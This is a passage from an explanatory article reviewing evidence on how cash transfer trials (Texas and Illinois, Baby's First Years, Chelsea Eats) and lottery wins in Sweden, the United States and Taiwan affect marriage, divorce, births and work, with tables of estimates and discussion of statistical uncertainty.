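However, an April 2026 seminar abstract, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, gave the opposite result for the same experiment. Recipients in a relationship trusted their partners less and were less likely to report being happy together. The August abstract does not explain the change.

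One possible cause is a coding error. Survey answers often run from 1 to 5, with 1 as the best answer on some questions and 5 on others. The researchers have to reverse some scales before combining them, and a mistake at that step would flip the sign of a result without changing its size. If the team made this mistake in April and then fixed it, the August result could be sound.

The effect may also be so small that its direction depends on choices in the analysis, such as whom to include. Only people in a relationship can answer questions about trust in a partner. If recipients ended more of their unhappy relationships, the remaining ones would be happier on average, even if no couple had become happier. Changing whose answers count could then reverse the direction of a small effect.

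Both explanations are guesses. Until the researchers explain the reversal, we have no good reason to prefer either direction, and the August result shouldn't be taken to confirm what happened in Winnipeg. The two abstracts agree on household stability, decision-making and the division of labour, and both report less partner violence on some measures, so the doubt about trust doesn't extend to the whole study.

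Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the gain faded in the second and had disappeared by the third. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern. If cash helps couples mainly by reducing stress, most of the benefit may have come early and not lasted.

### Decisions, housework and partner violence

Rhodes and colleagues had expected that having their own money might change people's bargaining power with romantic partners, as well as with employers and landlords. In economic models of the household, the partner who could manage better alone can ask for more, such as a larger say over spending or less of the cleaning. The team found only limited changes in who made decisions and how couples divided the work.

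The payment may have been a weak test of the idea. The study included few couples. They knew the money would stop after three years, and habits about who cooks or collects the children may take longer to change. Still, the result does not support the prediction that a monthly payment will by itself make housework more equal.

Some measures of partner violence fell, particularly for women. Rhodes and colleagues treat this result cautiously because so few participants reported any violence that a handful of cases could change the estimate, and because most of the declines were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

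Cash might also reduce violence by helping people leave abusive partners. In the employment paper, about 3.1% of control participants reported that a relationship had ended because of abuse, and the payment raised that figure by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.8 to +1.2. There is no sign that the payment helped many more people leave, but such breakups are too rare for this sample to rule out a rise or fall of a quarter.

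### Less work for recipients and for their partners

The clearest effects within the household concern paid work. The table gives the estimates from the January 2026 revision.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the $1,000 payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient has a job | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Recipient's weekly hours | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Weekly hours of recipient and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
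| Weekly hours of the whole household | 48.2 | −2.4 | −4.2 to −0.6 |

The first row combines employers' reports to state agencies with survey answers. Separately, the employers' reports show a fall of 6.6 points and the surveys show a fall of 2.3, perhaps partly because employers' reports miss much contract and gig work.

Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would have been without them. Vivalt and colleagues' preferred estimate for the whole household is a drop of $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each dollar of extra cash. This figure is less certain because it relies on each participant's guess at the income of everyone in the household. It implies that other members together earned about $1,400 less. Rhodes and colleagues put that loss at about $1,700.

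Vivalt and colleagues describe the partners' cut in hours as comparable to the recipients' own. Subtracting the second row of the table from the third gives a cut of 1.2 hours a week, but that is an average over all participants, most of whom did not live with a partner. If about a third did, each partner worked roughly three and a half fewer hours a week, so partners may have cut back more than recipients. This calculation is rough, and it relies on an estimate that the team had not planned in advance and that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

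The April abstract reported that partners were about 4 points less likely to have a job. In the August version, partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job. Other household members were more likely to take part in education or training, so some of the lost pay may be an investment. Recipients more often reported that someone at home had gone without healthcare, which is surprising for a richer household. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that seeing doctors more often may have made families aware of needs they hadn't noticed.

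The fall in work came mostly from people without a bachelor's degree, who worked 2.1 fewer hours a week. Graduates worked 0.2 fewer hours, with an interval from 2.4 fewer to 2.0 more. That interval is too wide to show that graduates respond differently, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. After the payments stopped, the gap in employment between recipients and controls narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

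The researchers asked participants to record whole days in a phone app, on randomly chosen weekdays and weekend days. In these diaries, recipients spent about 1.4 fewer hours a week on paid work. They used the time largely for leisure, non-commuting travel and other activities. The data rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for a job.

Participants also recorded in their diaries who else was present. Time with partners, children and friends barely changed. Before the correction, only time with the boss clearly fell. These results give little support to the hope that a basic income will give families more time together. However, average work hours changed by only one or two a week, while someone who loses a full-time job has 40 hours to fill.

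The payments raised parents' spending on their children by $32 a month, or about 13%, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025). Parents also reported supervising their children more closely. Parents in the control group reported about 45 hours of childcare a week, and the payments changed this by about a minute, with a margin of error of 2.3 hours either way. Childcare is hard to measure because many parents watch a child while cooking or working, so the surveys could miss small changes in the quality of that time.

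### No rise in births

Krause and colleagues measured births by asking participants whether they had had or adopted a child during the study, and by using a Census Bureau file that links children to parents through Social Security and address records. Neither source showed an effect. The survey data rule out an increase of more than 0.03 children per participant, and the Census data rule out more than 0.02. An increase in childbearing of more than about 15% is therefore unlikely.

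The payment also had no detectable effect on how much people wanted a pregnancy in the next year, which they rated from 1 to 10. Among those who did not want one, it did not change whether they used contraception or how reliable their method was, although the sample for reliability was small.

Two other results complicate this. Recipients were 1.6 percentage points more likely to report a positive pregnancy test in the past year, and among those who did, a larger share had or planned an abortion. Together, these results could mean that the money led to more pregnancies but not more births. But when Krause and colleagues separate the states, they find more positive pregnancy tests only in Texas and more abortions only in Illinois. Neither overall result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of statistical tests, so chance could reasonably explain both.

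A permanent payment that raised births by 10% would be a large success for a country worried about its birth rate, but that effect is within the 15% limit, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it. The participants also had reason to wait to have children, since the payments were temporary and the first year fell during a pandemic.

However, the payments did not even lead a noticeable number of couples to have planned children sooner, although the money raised household income by 40% and the participants were at the ages when most people have children. Low income alone was probably not what kept most of them from having a child in those three years.

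## Monthly cash for new mothers, and a pandemic cash programme in Chelsea

The Texas and Illinois trial found no rise in marriage among low-income adults in general. Another American trial, Baby's First Years, made smaller payments to mothers who had just given birth, and a year later more of them were married.

Between May 2018 and June 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers who reported household incomes below the federal poverty line from hospital maternity wards in New York City, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20 a month. The money arrived on a debit card and did not change if the mother worked, married or separated. The researchers first promised 40 months of payments and later extended them to 76. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson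 and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger payment raised household income by 18% on average.

When their babies were born, about 21% of the mothers were married and 25% lived with a partner but weren't married. Most of the others had no partner at home.

### More marriages in the first year

*Income Support, Marriage, and Family Stability*, by Shah, Gennetian and colleagues, compares the two groups around the child's first, second and third birthdays. The table gives the effect of the larger payment in percentage points, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

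| Outcome | $20 group, average over three years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with a husband | 23.5% | +5.2 (+0.5 to +9.9) | +1.3 (−3.4 to +6.0) | +2.8 (−2.1 to +7.7) |
| Lives with an unmarried partner | 22.4% | −4.6 (−9.7 to +0.5) | −0.8 (−5.9 to +4.3) | −4.5 (−9.4 to +0.4) |
| Lives with no partner | 54.1% | −0.8 (−6.3 to +4.7) | −0.5 (−6.2 to +5.2) | +1.8 (−4.3 to +7.9) |
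| Separated since the last interview | 12.4% | −3.6 (−7.7 to +0.5) | −2.7 (−6.4 to +1.0) | +1.5 (−2.0 to +5.0) |

Marriage rose by 24% in relative terms in the first year, and nearly all the extra marriages were to the baby's father. The increase came mainly from couples who already lived together. Among mothers who were cohabiting at the birth, 34% of the $333 group had married a year later, compared with 20% of the $20 group. In the $333 group, 20% had no partner at home, compared with 30% in the $20 group. Only about 80 mothers in the $333 group had been cohabiting, so the difference amounts to roughly a dozen extra marriages.

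Shah and colleagues counted a mother as married if she listed a husband among the people living with her. This definition is loose, since at year three 59 of the 231 mothers who listed a husband were not legally married, and 55 mothers who were legally married did not list one. The interviewers also asked each mother directly whether she was legally married to the child's father. By that measure the first-year effect was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the interval, from about 0.7 to 5.7, still excluded zero, so the finding of an effect doesn't depend on the looser definition.

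The random draw put more single mothers in the $333 group, where 50% had never married and had no partner at home, compared with 43% in the other group. Shah and colleagues adjusted for this difference. Single mothers rarely married within a year, so the imbalance was more likely to hide a rise in marriage than to produce a false one.

A bigger worry is that the first-year rise in marriage could be due to chance. The researchers registered their measures of marriage and family structure in advance, but there were many of them, and after correction for the number of tests, the p-value for the rise was 0.16. This means that if the cash had changed none of the related outcomes, at least one of them would still show a result this strong about one time in six. The rise is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

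### Whether the gap lasted

By year two most of the gap had closed, because mothers in the $20 group had been marrying too. At year three the gap was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues think part of the first-year effect came from couples marrying sooner than they otherwise would have. Cain and Wissoker made a similar argument about divorces in Seattle and Denver. Shah and colleagues also cite research finding that early twentieth-century pensions for poor mothers delayed widows' remarriage but did not change how many eventually remarried.

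It is unclear whether the effect lasted, because the interval for year three includes both zero and a gap as large as the one in year one. The COVID-19 pandemic may also have weakened an effect that would otherwise have continued, since most of the first-year interviews took place before it and the second-year interviews took place at its height.

The trial found no sign that cash raised single parenthood, although the data don't rule out a rise of up to about 8 percentage points at year three. The evidence on existing marriages is much weaker, because only about 200 of the mothers were married at the start. Among these mothers, those receiving $333 a month were 6 points more likely to be living without a partner at year three, with an interval from 6 points less likely to 18 points more. Shah and colleagues report that the cash did not destabilise existing marriages, but a sample this small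 could easily miss a harmful effect.

Other American programmes have had mixed effects. Shah and colleagues cite welfare experiments from the 1990s in which letting mothers keep more of their benefits as they earned raised marriage by 18%. They also cite a study which found that the temporary increase in the Child Tax Credit in 2021 reduced the share of low-income mothers living with a partner, which looks more like the independence effect.

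### No extra income from husbands

Shah and colleagues found that the larger payments did not increase the income that spouses and partners brought in, although a husband's second income is one argument for encouraging marriage. In the first year, spouses and partners in the $333 group contributed about $1,300 less to the household than those in the $20 group, counting mothers without a partner as receiving nothing. The difference was significant only at the 10% level and had disappeared by year three. Total household income, including the payments, was still about $3,000 a year higher in the $333 group.

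Among households with a husband, the first-year gap in his contribution was much larger, at nearly $5,600. Shah and colleagues attribute it to husbands working less because the family had more money. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the gap exceeds a full year's payments of $3,996. The first-year interview also asked about earnings in the previous calendar year. For a mother who gave birth in December 2018, nearly all of that year came before her first payment, so some of the gap may have existed before the payments began.

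The group of men in the comparison also changes. If cash leads more low-earning fathers to marry, husbands' average earnings will fall even if no man works less. Shah and colleagues found no clear difference in the husbands' age or schooling, but their earnings could still differ. When the researchers followed the same couples from cohabitation into marriage, the man's contribution rose by about $1,000 a year, with a margin of error of nearly $3,800 either way.

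### Why couples might marry without getting on better

The extra marriages do not seem to reflect happier relationships. *Unconditional cash transfers and romantic relationship outcomes* (2025), which used data from the same trial, found almost no difference in relationship quality at year one or year two, and no significant effect on relationship status. At year one the odds were 6% lower with the larger payment, but the interval ran from 38% lower to 42% higher. There was little evidence that the money helped any subgroup of mothers.

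The trial's own researchers, Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, tested the argument that money relieves strain at home. Their paper *Can Cash Transfers Improve Maternal Well-being and Family Processes* reports small and mostly non-significant declines in relationship quality over three years, and small increases in mothers' distress. The mothers knew that the study paid some people $333 and others $20, which may have affected how they answered questions about their feelings.

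These findings can be consistent with a rise in marriage because the studies measure different things. If a couple who live together get married, Shah and colleagues record a change, but a measure of whether the mother has a partner stays the same. Shah and colleagues also found no change in the share of mothers living alone, so the studies agree on that narrower question. The samples also differ, because only mothers with a partner can rate the relationship. The marriage effect was clear only at year one, and it came mostly from a small group of cohabiting couples, who would have little influence on an average across all couples.

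The money may also have removed an obstacle to marriage without changing how the couple felt about each other. Shah and colleagues cite research in which low-income couples say they want to reach a certain level of financial security before they marry. An extra $333 a month could bring a couple who already get on well to that level, while their answers about trust or arguments might stay the same. However, the payments did not raise the share of mothers who said they planned to marry the baby's father. That is hard to reconcile with this explanation, unless mothers who already had such plans were carrying them out.

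Marriage may also have drawbacks for some of these mothers. In another analysis of the trial that Shah and colleagues cite, Maya Escueta and her co-authors found that the cash increased emotional abuse among married mothers, especially those with little bargaining power, but not among cohabiting mothers. In Texas and Illinois, by contrast, some measures of partner violence fell.

### More pregnancies, but no clear rise in births

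Costanzo and colleagues followed 957 of the mothers to see whether they became pregnant again. The effects in the table are adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, and the intervals are approximate.

| Outcome since the first baby | $20 group | $333 group | Adjusted effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pregnancy by year 2 | 24.6% | 29.3% | +5.0 points | −0.9 to +10.9 |
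| Pregnant by year 2, or at the year 3 interview | 28.0% | 33.8% | +5.8 points | −0.3 to +11.9 |
| Same, plus births between the two interviews | 33.5% | 38.5% | +4.8 points | −1.5 to +11.1 |
| Gave birth by year 2 | 13.0% | 16.4% | +3.7 points | −1.0 to +8.4 |
| Gave birth by year 3 | 23.7% | 25.8% | +1.7 points | −4.0 to +7.4 |

The trend towards more pregnancies is just short of statistical significance. It is weaker in the third row, the more complete measure because it includes women who conceived after one interview and gave birth before the next. Costanzo and colleagues found no clear effect on miscarriages or abortions, but they asked about these only at year two.

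The trial's finding is weak evidence that money has no effect on births. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 7.5 to 8.5 percentage points, about a third of the birth rate in the $20 group. The larger trial in Texas and Illinois, which also found no rise, ruled out much smaller increases.

Births may also have come sooner without becoming more common. Mothers in the $333 group were more likely to have another baby in the second year, but the two groups looked similar by the end of the third. On average, the $333 group's next babies arrived about a month and a half earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

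By year two, the payments had raised births by 7.2 percentage points among mothers who were married or cohabiting at the start, and had almost no effect among the others. This fits the marriage results, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Costanzo and colleagues had not registered their fertility measures in advance. Of the 40 estimates in their main and subgroup results, two are significant at the 5% level, which is the average number expected if the cash had no effect.

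### Chelsea Eats

Chelsea is a city of about 40,000 people near Boston, with a large immigrant population. During the pandemic, many residents lost service jobs and could not claim federal help because they were undocumented. The city was handing out food boxes, and in November 2020 it started Chelsea Eats, which gave people money to buy their own food. J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Health Outcomes in Chelsea, Massachusetts* describes payments that lasted nine months, at $200 a month for one person, $300 for two and $400 for larger households. A lottery chose about 2,000 households from 3,615 applications.

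The winners spent more on food and had less financial distress than the losers, according to Harvard Kennedy School, whose researchers evaluated the programme. Hospital records showed 27% fewer emergency visits among the winners. School attendance and people's own ratings of their health did not change. None of the main findings the school lists concerns marriage, pregnancy or births.

In *Preanalysis Plan for the Chelsea Eats Study*, Liebman, Carlson and colleagues (2021) chose five primary outcomes: financial distress, food insecurity, satisfaction with food, health and school attendance. They also singled out employment and diet, and planned to treat everything else as exploratory. Finding more pregnancies among the winners would therefore be a reason for further research, but would not by itself show that cash raises fertility.

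Such a difference would also be easy to misread because of how the lottery worked. Applicants received extra tickets if they had a child under six, a school-age child or no working adult at home. Parents of young children were therefore more likely to win, and they are also more likely than most applicants to have another baby soon. Winners could have more pregnancies than losers even if the money had no effect. Liebman and colleagues planned to correct for this by giving more weight to winners with few tickets and losers with many.

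A couple who conceived when the first payment arrived would have had the baby at about the time of the last one, so the programme would have given them little help with the cost of raising a child. A rise in pregnancies would more likely mean that couples had gone ahead with a baby they had been putting off.

As in Texas and Illinois, the pandemic alone could not have caused a difference between the groups, but it may have made the money more important. Harvard Kennedy School reports that 54% of the children in the study sometimes or often did not get enough to eat at the start. In those conditions, a few hundred dollars a month could affect a family's plans even if it would not in a normal year.

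### New parents deciding whether to marry

Chelsea's programme was open to all kinds of poor households, including pensioners and people living alone, while Baby's First Years covered only poor women with a newborn, about 80% of them unmarried. Sociologists have called the months after a birth a "magic moment" for unmarried parents, because many are still together, hope to marry and respond when their finances improve.

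If cash affects marriage mainly when couples have a new baby, the result in Texas and Illinois is easier to understand. When that study began, only about 110 of the 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month were living with a partner they weren't married to, and only some of those couples would have had a new baby. Even a large effect on new parents would barely have changed the trial's marriage rate.

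## What lottery winners do about marriage, divorce and children

The American cash trials paid modest sums for a few years, mostly to people on low incomes. Lottery winners can receive several years' pay at once, come from every income group and keep the money whatever they do next. Swedish official registers record winners' marriages, divorces and children for a decade afterwards, so almost nobody drops out of the data.

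### Comparing players who had the same chance

People who buy many tickets may differ from people who buy few, so Cesarini and colleagues sorted Swedish players aged 18 to 44 into groups whose members had equal chances of winning, and compared people only within each group.

The data come from two lotteries and a savings scheme. Kombi is a monthly subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each of its 34 big winners with about 100 players who held the same number of tickets and were similar in age and sex. Triss is a scratch-card lottery, and people with certain winning cards go on television to draw the size of their prize. Some draw a lump sum of 50,000 to 5 million kronor, and others a monthly income that lasts 10 to 50 years. The researchers compared people who drew from the same list of prizes in the same year. Accounts in the savings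 scheme pay prizes in place of some of the interest, and for these the researchers mainly compared people who won the same number of prizes in the same draw.

Within these groups, a Swedish player's age, sex, schooling, marital status and number of children before the draw did not predict the size of the prize. The Seattle data failed a similar balance test.

About nine in ten of the sample's roughly 88,000 entries are for people who won nothing or less than 10,000 kronor. Triss players make up 2% of the entries but supply about three quarters of the useful variation in prizes. The results therefore mostly describe very large windfalls. One million kronor after tax, about $140,000 in 2010, was more than five times the median Swedish adult's yearly disposable income.

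### More marriages and children for men, earlier divorces for women

The table gives the effect of winning one million kronor, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second column shows what happened to people with very small prizes after two, five and ten years.

| Outcome | Small-prize winners | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried men who married | 8%, 16%, 26% | +2.9 points (+0.3 to +5.5) | +4.7 (+1.4 to +8.0) | +3.3 (−0.8 to +7.4) |
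| Unmarried women who married | 10%, 18%, 29% | +1.2 points (−1.6 to +4.0) | +0.7 (−2.5 to +3.9) | +1.2 (−3.4 to +5.8) |
| Married men who divorced | 4%, 9%, 15% | −2.0 points (−4.1 to +0.1) | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.3) | −6.4 (−10.5 to −2.4) |
| Married women who divorced | 4%, 8%, 14% | +3.7 points (+0.2 to +7.2) | +2.3 (−2.2 to +6.8) | −0.3 (−4.9 to +4.4) |
| Children per man | 0.07, 0.22, 0.42 | +0.021 (+0.001 to +0.040) | +0.043 (+0.007 to +0.079) | +0.056 (+0.004 to +0.108) |
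| Children per woman | 0.07, 0.20, 0.37 | +0.002 (−0.013 to +0.017) | +0.009 (−0.024 to +0.041) | +0.008 (−0.029 to +0.045) |

The prize made unmarried men 30% more likely to marry within five years. The estimated effect after ten years is smaller and its confidence interval includes zero, so some of these men may only have married sooner than they would have otherwise. Male winners also had 14% more children over ten years, or about one extra child for every 18 men who won a million kronor.

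For women, the estimated effects on marriage and births are close to zero. The intervals for women and men overlap, and the difference between the sexes on both outcomes could be due to chance. The difference on divorce is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap as large as the one at two years less than 1% of the time.

A win nearly doubled a married woman's chance of divorcing within two years, but by ten years the difference had disappeared. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the money led couples whose marriages were already failing to divorce sooner. Cain and Wissoker made the same argument about the Seattle and Denver experiments with much weaker data. In the lottery study, the effect clearly shrank between two and ten years, by statistical tests, although the confidence interval at ten years still includes a lasting rise or fall of more than 4 percentage points.

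The researchers tested for effects on three outcomes over three time spans, for men, women and both together, which made 27 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, nine effects remained significant, including those on men's marriages at five years, on men having children over all three time spans, and on women's divorces at two years.

None of the falls in men's divorces was robust to further checks. Ordinary standard errors can be too small when few people have large prizes and the outcome is rare, so Cesarini and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of results in which the prize had no effect. Chance alone produced a ten-year fall as large as the observed one in about 6% of the simulations, before any correction for multiple tests. The fall shrank from 6.4 points to 0.8 when they included winners up to age 64, and to 2.2 when they left out prizes above 4 million kronor. With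 the wider age range, the rise in women's early divorces also shrank, to 1.6 points, but remained clearly above zero.

### Which winners responded

The rise in marriages came mainly from men whose incomes before the win were below the median. A windfall may matter most to men who had seemed too poor to marry, either to potential partners or to themselves. Early divorces rose only among women with below-median incomes, while divorces among women with higher incomes fell in the long run. This pattern fits the independence effect, since a woman on a good salary can already afford to leave. Cesarini and colleagues treat all these comparisons as only suggestive, because the sample was split into small groups to make them.

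They also compared couples by how close the spouses were in age and education. A wife's win raised divorce within two years by 4.1 percentage points among poorly matched couples and lowered it by 2.6 points among well-matched ones. Neither effect alone is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is statistically significant. This supports the idea that money ends weak marriages but not stronger ones.

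Male winners had more children partly because they spent more time married. The researchers estimate that marriage and divorce account for 20% to 40% of the increase, based on the usual difference in births between married and unmarried men. This assumes that men did not marry because they had decided to have children. The effect on births differed most between men and women among winners over 35, when age limits women's fertility more than men's. The Swedish results therefore do not show that men want children more than women do.

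### Winners in the United States and Taiwan

American tax forms record the size of a lottery prize but not how many tickets the winner bought, so researchers cannot group people who had equal chances of winning. In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2023) study about 888,000 people who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. They measure the difference in how winners of large and small prizes changed after the win, then subtract the same difference among people of the same age who had not yet won but would six years later. This removes any usual difference between the kinds of people who win large and small prizes. Before the win, marriage trends did not differ between the two groups.

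Yung-Yu Tsai and colleagues used a broadly similar method to study lottery winners in Taiwan. Cesarini and colleagues converted all the estimates to the effect of a $100,000 win after five years, then pooled them, giving more weight to more precise estimates.

| Country | Unmarried winners who are now married | Married winners who are still married | Children per 100 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +2.4 points (+0.7 to +4.1) | +0.5 points (−1.4 to +2.4) | +2.1 (+0.3 to +3.9) |
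| United States | +1.2 points (+0.2 to +2.2) | −1.0 points (−1.9 to −0.0) | +0.1 (−0.9 to +1.0) |
| Taiwan | +1.0 points (+0.3 to +1.7) | – | +1.4 (+0.6 to +2.1) |
| Pooled | +1.2 points (+0.7 to +1.8) | −0.7 points (−1.5 to +0.2) | +1.0 (+0.4 to +1.5) |

The evidence is strongest for marriage, which rose in all three countries. In the United States, the increase was 2.7 percentage points after one year, about the same for men and women, but it had shrunk by more than half by the fifth year. A little over half of that decline came from the extra marriages breaking up, and the rest came from other people marrying too. Prizes of $10,000 to $50,000 had little effect. Larger prizes had larger effects, up to nearly 9 points for prizes of $250,000 to $500,000, but the effect did not grow beyond that range.

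Bulman and colleagues found that married American women became somewhat more likely to divorce after winning the lottery, especially those with low earnings. They found no clear effect for married men, which is another reason to doubt the large fall in divorce reported for Swedish men.

The three estimates behind the pooled figure for children differ by slightly more than chance would normally produce (p ≈ 0.045), so the average may not describe any of the countries well. In the United States, childless winners were 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a baby in the year after the win, compared with a usual rate of 4.5%, but after five years they had no more children than other people. Only prizes above $1 million seemed to increase the total, by 0.07 children, and that result was marginally significant. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage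 and Fertility*, also conclude that money mostly brings births forward.

More than half of the early births were to winners who got married after the win. The new parents were also disproportionately neither working nor studying while the child was very young, so some couples may have been waiting until one of them could afford to stay at home. An extra child costs parents much less in Sweden than in the United States. That could explain why a windfall raised total births in Sweden, but no study has tested this.

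A third American study, *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023), gives a more favourable picture of marriage. It covers about 91,000 people who had won at least $30,000. Cesarini and colleagues' conversion of the published results implies that $100,000 raised marriage among single winners by 0.8 percentage points within five years and lowered divorce among married ones by 0.7. Both estimates are very precise, but the divorce result is probably wrong because it comes from comparing people who have already won with people who will win later. Bulman and colleagues found that Americans who win any amount, even $600, are afterwards more likely to marry and to stay married. A $600 prize is very unlikely to save a marriage. People may tend to win when their lives are changing for other reasons, and a comparison based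 only on timing counts those changes as effects of the money.

Scott Hankins and Mark Hoekstra reported in 2011 that winning the lottery made single women in Florida less likely to marry. Scaled to a $100,000 prize, their estimate is a fall of 20 percentage points within three years, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35. For men, the interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 14. The study had too few winners, and their prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 were too small, for it to detect effects of a plausible size. When such a study finds a statistically significant effect, the estimate is usually far too large. In the much larger American sample, single women were more likely to marry after a win.

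The oldest comparison comes from a land lottery in Georgia in 1832. Winners received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay, and over the next 18 years they had on average 0.18 more children than the losers. Children then worked on farms and cost little to educate, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern salary earner would respond.

### Why it could matter which spouse wins

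Cesarini and colleagues explain the Swedish divorce results with a model in which a marriage ends once either spouse would be better off single. The model produces the observed pattern only when the winner keeps more than half the prize after a divorce and money is worth different amounts to husbands and wives inside and outside marriage.

A simplified version shows why both are necessary. Suppose the winner has the use of a share *a* of the prize L, whether the couple stay together or part. Write g for the value of an extra krona to a person when married, minus its value to that person when single. The prize then changes the couple's combined gain from being married by

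L × [a × g(winner) + (1 − a) × g(spouse)]

Suppose that an extra 100 kronor is worth 20 kronor less to the wife if she is married than if she is single, and 20 kronor more to the husband if he is married than if he is single. The table shows how a prize of 100 kronor changes each spouse's gain from staying married.

| Who wins | Wife | Husband | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with an equal split | −10 | +10 | 0 |
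| Wife, who keeps 75% | −15 | +5 | −10 |
| Husband, who keeps 75% | −5 | +15 | +10 |

Who wins makes no difference if the couple splits the prize equally. If the winner keeps three quarters, a wife's prize weakens the marriage and a husband's strengthens it. Every figure in the table would be zero if money were worth the same to both spouses inside and outside marriage.

The researchers suggest that a married woman may benefit less from extra money because she does more of the housework and has less time and freedom to spend it on herself. They don't measure this directly, but they do have evidence on how couples divide their wealth. About 11% of Swedish married couples register an agreement that changes the legal default of equal division. In a sample of 997 such agreements, a third excluded all property from division and more than half reserved particular assets, such as a house or an inheritance.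 In about 30% of divorcing couples with children, one spouse held at least 80% of the wealth before they separated, and the imbalance persisted afterwards. These figures describe wealth in general, and a lottery prize might be easier or harder to keep in a divorce than a family business.

### The breadwinner alternative

The norm that husbands should be the breadwinners could also explain the results, even if couples split everything equally. A husband's prize would confirm his role and make the marriage more satisfying, while a wife's prize would undermine his role.

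The two explanations make different predictions for couples who stay together. If the winner could leave with most of the money, he or she has a stronger bargaining position and should get more of the benefit at home. Under the breadwinner explanation, if a divorce would split the money equally and the husband cares more than his wife about the norm, the benefit should go mainly to the spouse who didn't win. A wife who wins has to compensate her husband for his injured pride, while a husband who wins already enjoys his status, so more of the money can go to his wife.

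The Swedish evidence suggests that couples divide lottery winnings unequally. Winners kept about two thirds of the prize wealth in their own names and reduced their own work more than their spouses did. Data on life satisfaction and mental-health prescriptions also suggest this, but they are too imprecise to add much support.

This test does not rule out every version of the breadwinner model, however. If the wife cares more about the norm than the husband does, the model also predicts that the winner gains most, because she needs more compensation when she wins and less when he does. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same marriage. Studies of how couples share earning and housework test the norm more directly.

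American divorce law provides another test. Some states require divorcing couples to split lottery winnings equally, while others leave the split to judges. Bulman and colleagues found that winning led to more divorces only in the states where judges have discretion. A breadwinner norm doesn't obviously explain this difference. But Golosov and colleagues cite court decisions showing that judges almost everywhere treat winnings as belonging equally to both spouses. If so, the states may differ instead in how uncertain couples are about the split. Bulman and colleagues similarly suggest that spouses who know what each would get can renegotiate their life together, while spouses who disagree about it may end up in court.

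Whichever mechanism is correct, the Swedish and American results both suggest that cash is more likely to lead to divorce when it goes to a wife who has little income of her own and expects to keep the money. A benefit paid separately to each adult would give such wives money they could expect to keep.

### How much winners cut their work

Most winners keep their jobs but earn less. Golosov and colleagues estimate that American households reduce their yearly earnings by about $2.30 for every $100 they win. A $140,000 prize would reduce earnings by about $3,200 a year. The reduction is $1.30 per $100 for the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 for the richest quarter.

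To compare a prize with an income, the researchers treat it as a sum that people spread over the rest of their lives. Measured this way, each extra dollar a year reduces household earnings by about 50 cents. The reduction in the Texas and Illinois trial was much smaller, at 28 cents, but people in the trial knew that the payments would stop after three years, so they had more reason to keep their jobs. Winners in Sweden and the Netherlands reduced their earnings less than Americans did, even when the researchers measured prizes and earnings the same way.

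Some winners also chose different work. An extra $10,000 a year made employees 2.2 percentage points more likely to move to an employer with lower average pay, from a base of 23%, and 2.1 points less likely to move to one with higher pay. Golosov and colleagues think they were trading pay for better conditions. The effects on families therefore do not come from money alone, since a winner may also have more time or a less demanding job.

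### What a monthly payment is worth as a prize

To apply the Swedish results to a basic income, we need to convert monthly payments into a lump sum. A dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest. Cesarini and colleagues discount the monthly Triss prizes at 2% a year. If we treat $1,000 a month as $12,000 at the end of each year, three years of payments are worth

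12,000 / 1.02 + 12,000 / 1.02² + 12,000 / 1.02³ ≈ $34,600

At the 2010 exchange rate of 7.2 kronor to the dollar, this is about 250,000 kronor. The same payment for twenty years is worth about $196,000, or 1.41 million kronor. The next table multiplies the Swedish estimates by these amounts.

| Effect of $1,000 a month | For 3 years | For 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried men who marry within 5 years | +1.2 points (+0.4 to +2.0) | +6.6 points (+2.0 to +11.2) |
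| Married women who divorce within 2 years | +0.9 points (+0.0 to +1.8) | +5.2 points (+0.2 to +10.2) |
| Children per man within 10 years | +0.014 (+0.001 to +0.027) | +0.080 (+0.006 to +0.153) |

Roughly a third of the 1,000 people who received this payment in Texas and Illinois were men. An effect of 0.014 children per man would mean about five extra children among them over ten years. Even if all 3,000 participants had been men and the researchers had followed them for a decade, the smallest effect the trial could have reliably detected would be about 0.07 children per man, five times as large, assuming births vary between men about as much as they would by chance. Detecting an effect of 0.014 would take roughly 75,000 people. So the trial's finding of no rise in births is compatible with the Swedish lottery results.

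These predictions assume, among other things, that effects are proportional, so that a quarter of the money has a quarter of the effect. The evidence on this conflicts. In Sweden, the effects per krona on men's marriages and women's divorces became larger when the researchers left out the biggest prizes, which suggests that the first few hundred thousand kronor matter most. In the United States, prizes below $50,000 hardly affected marriage.

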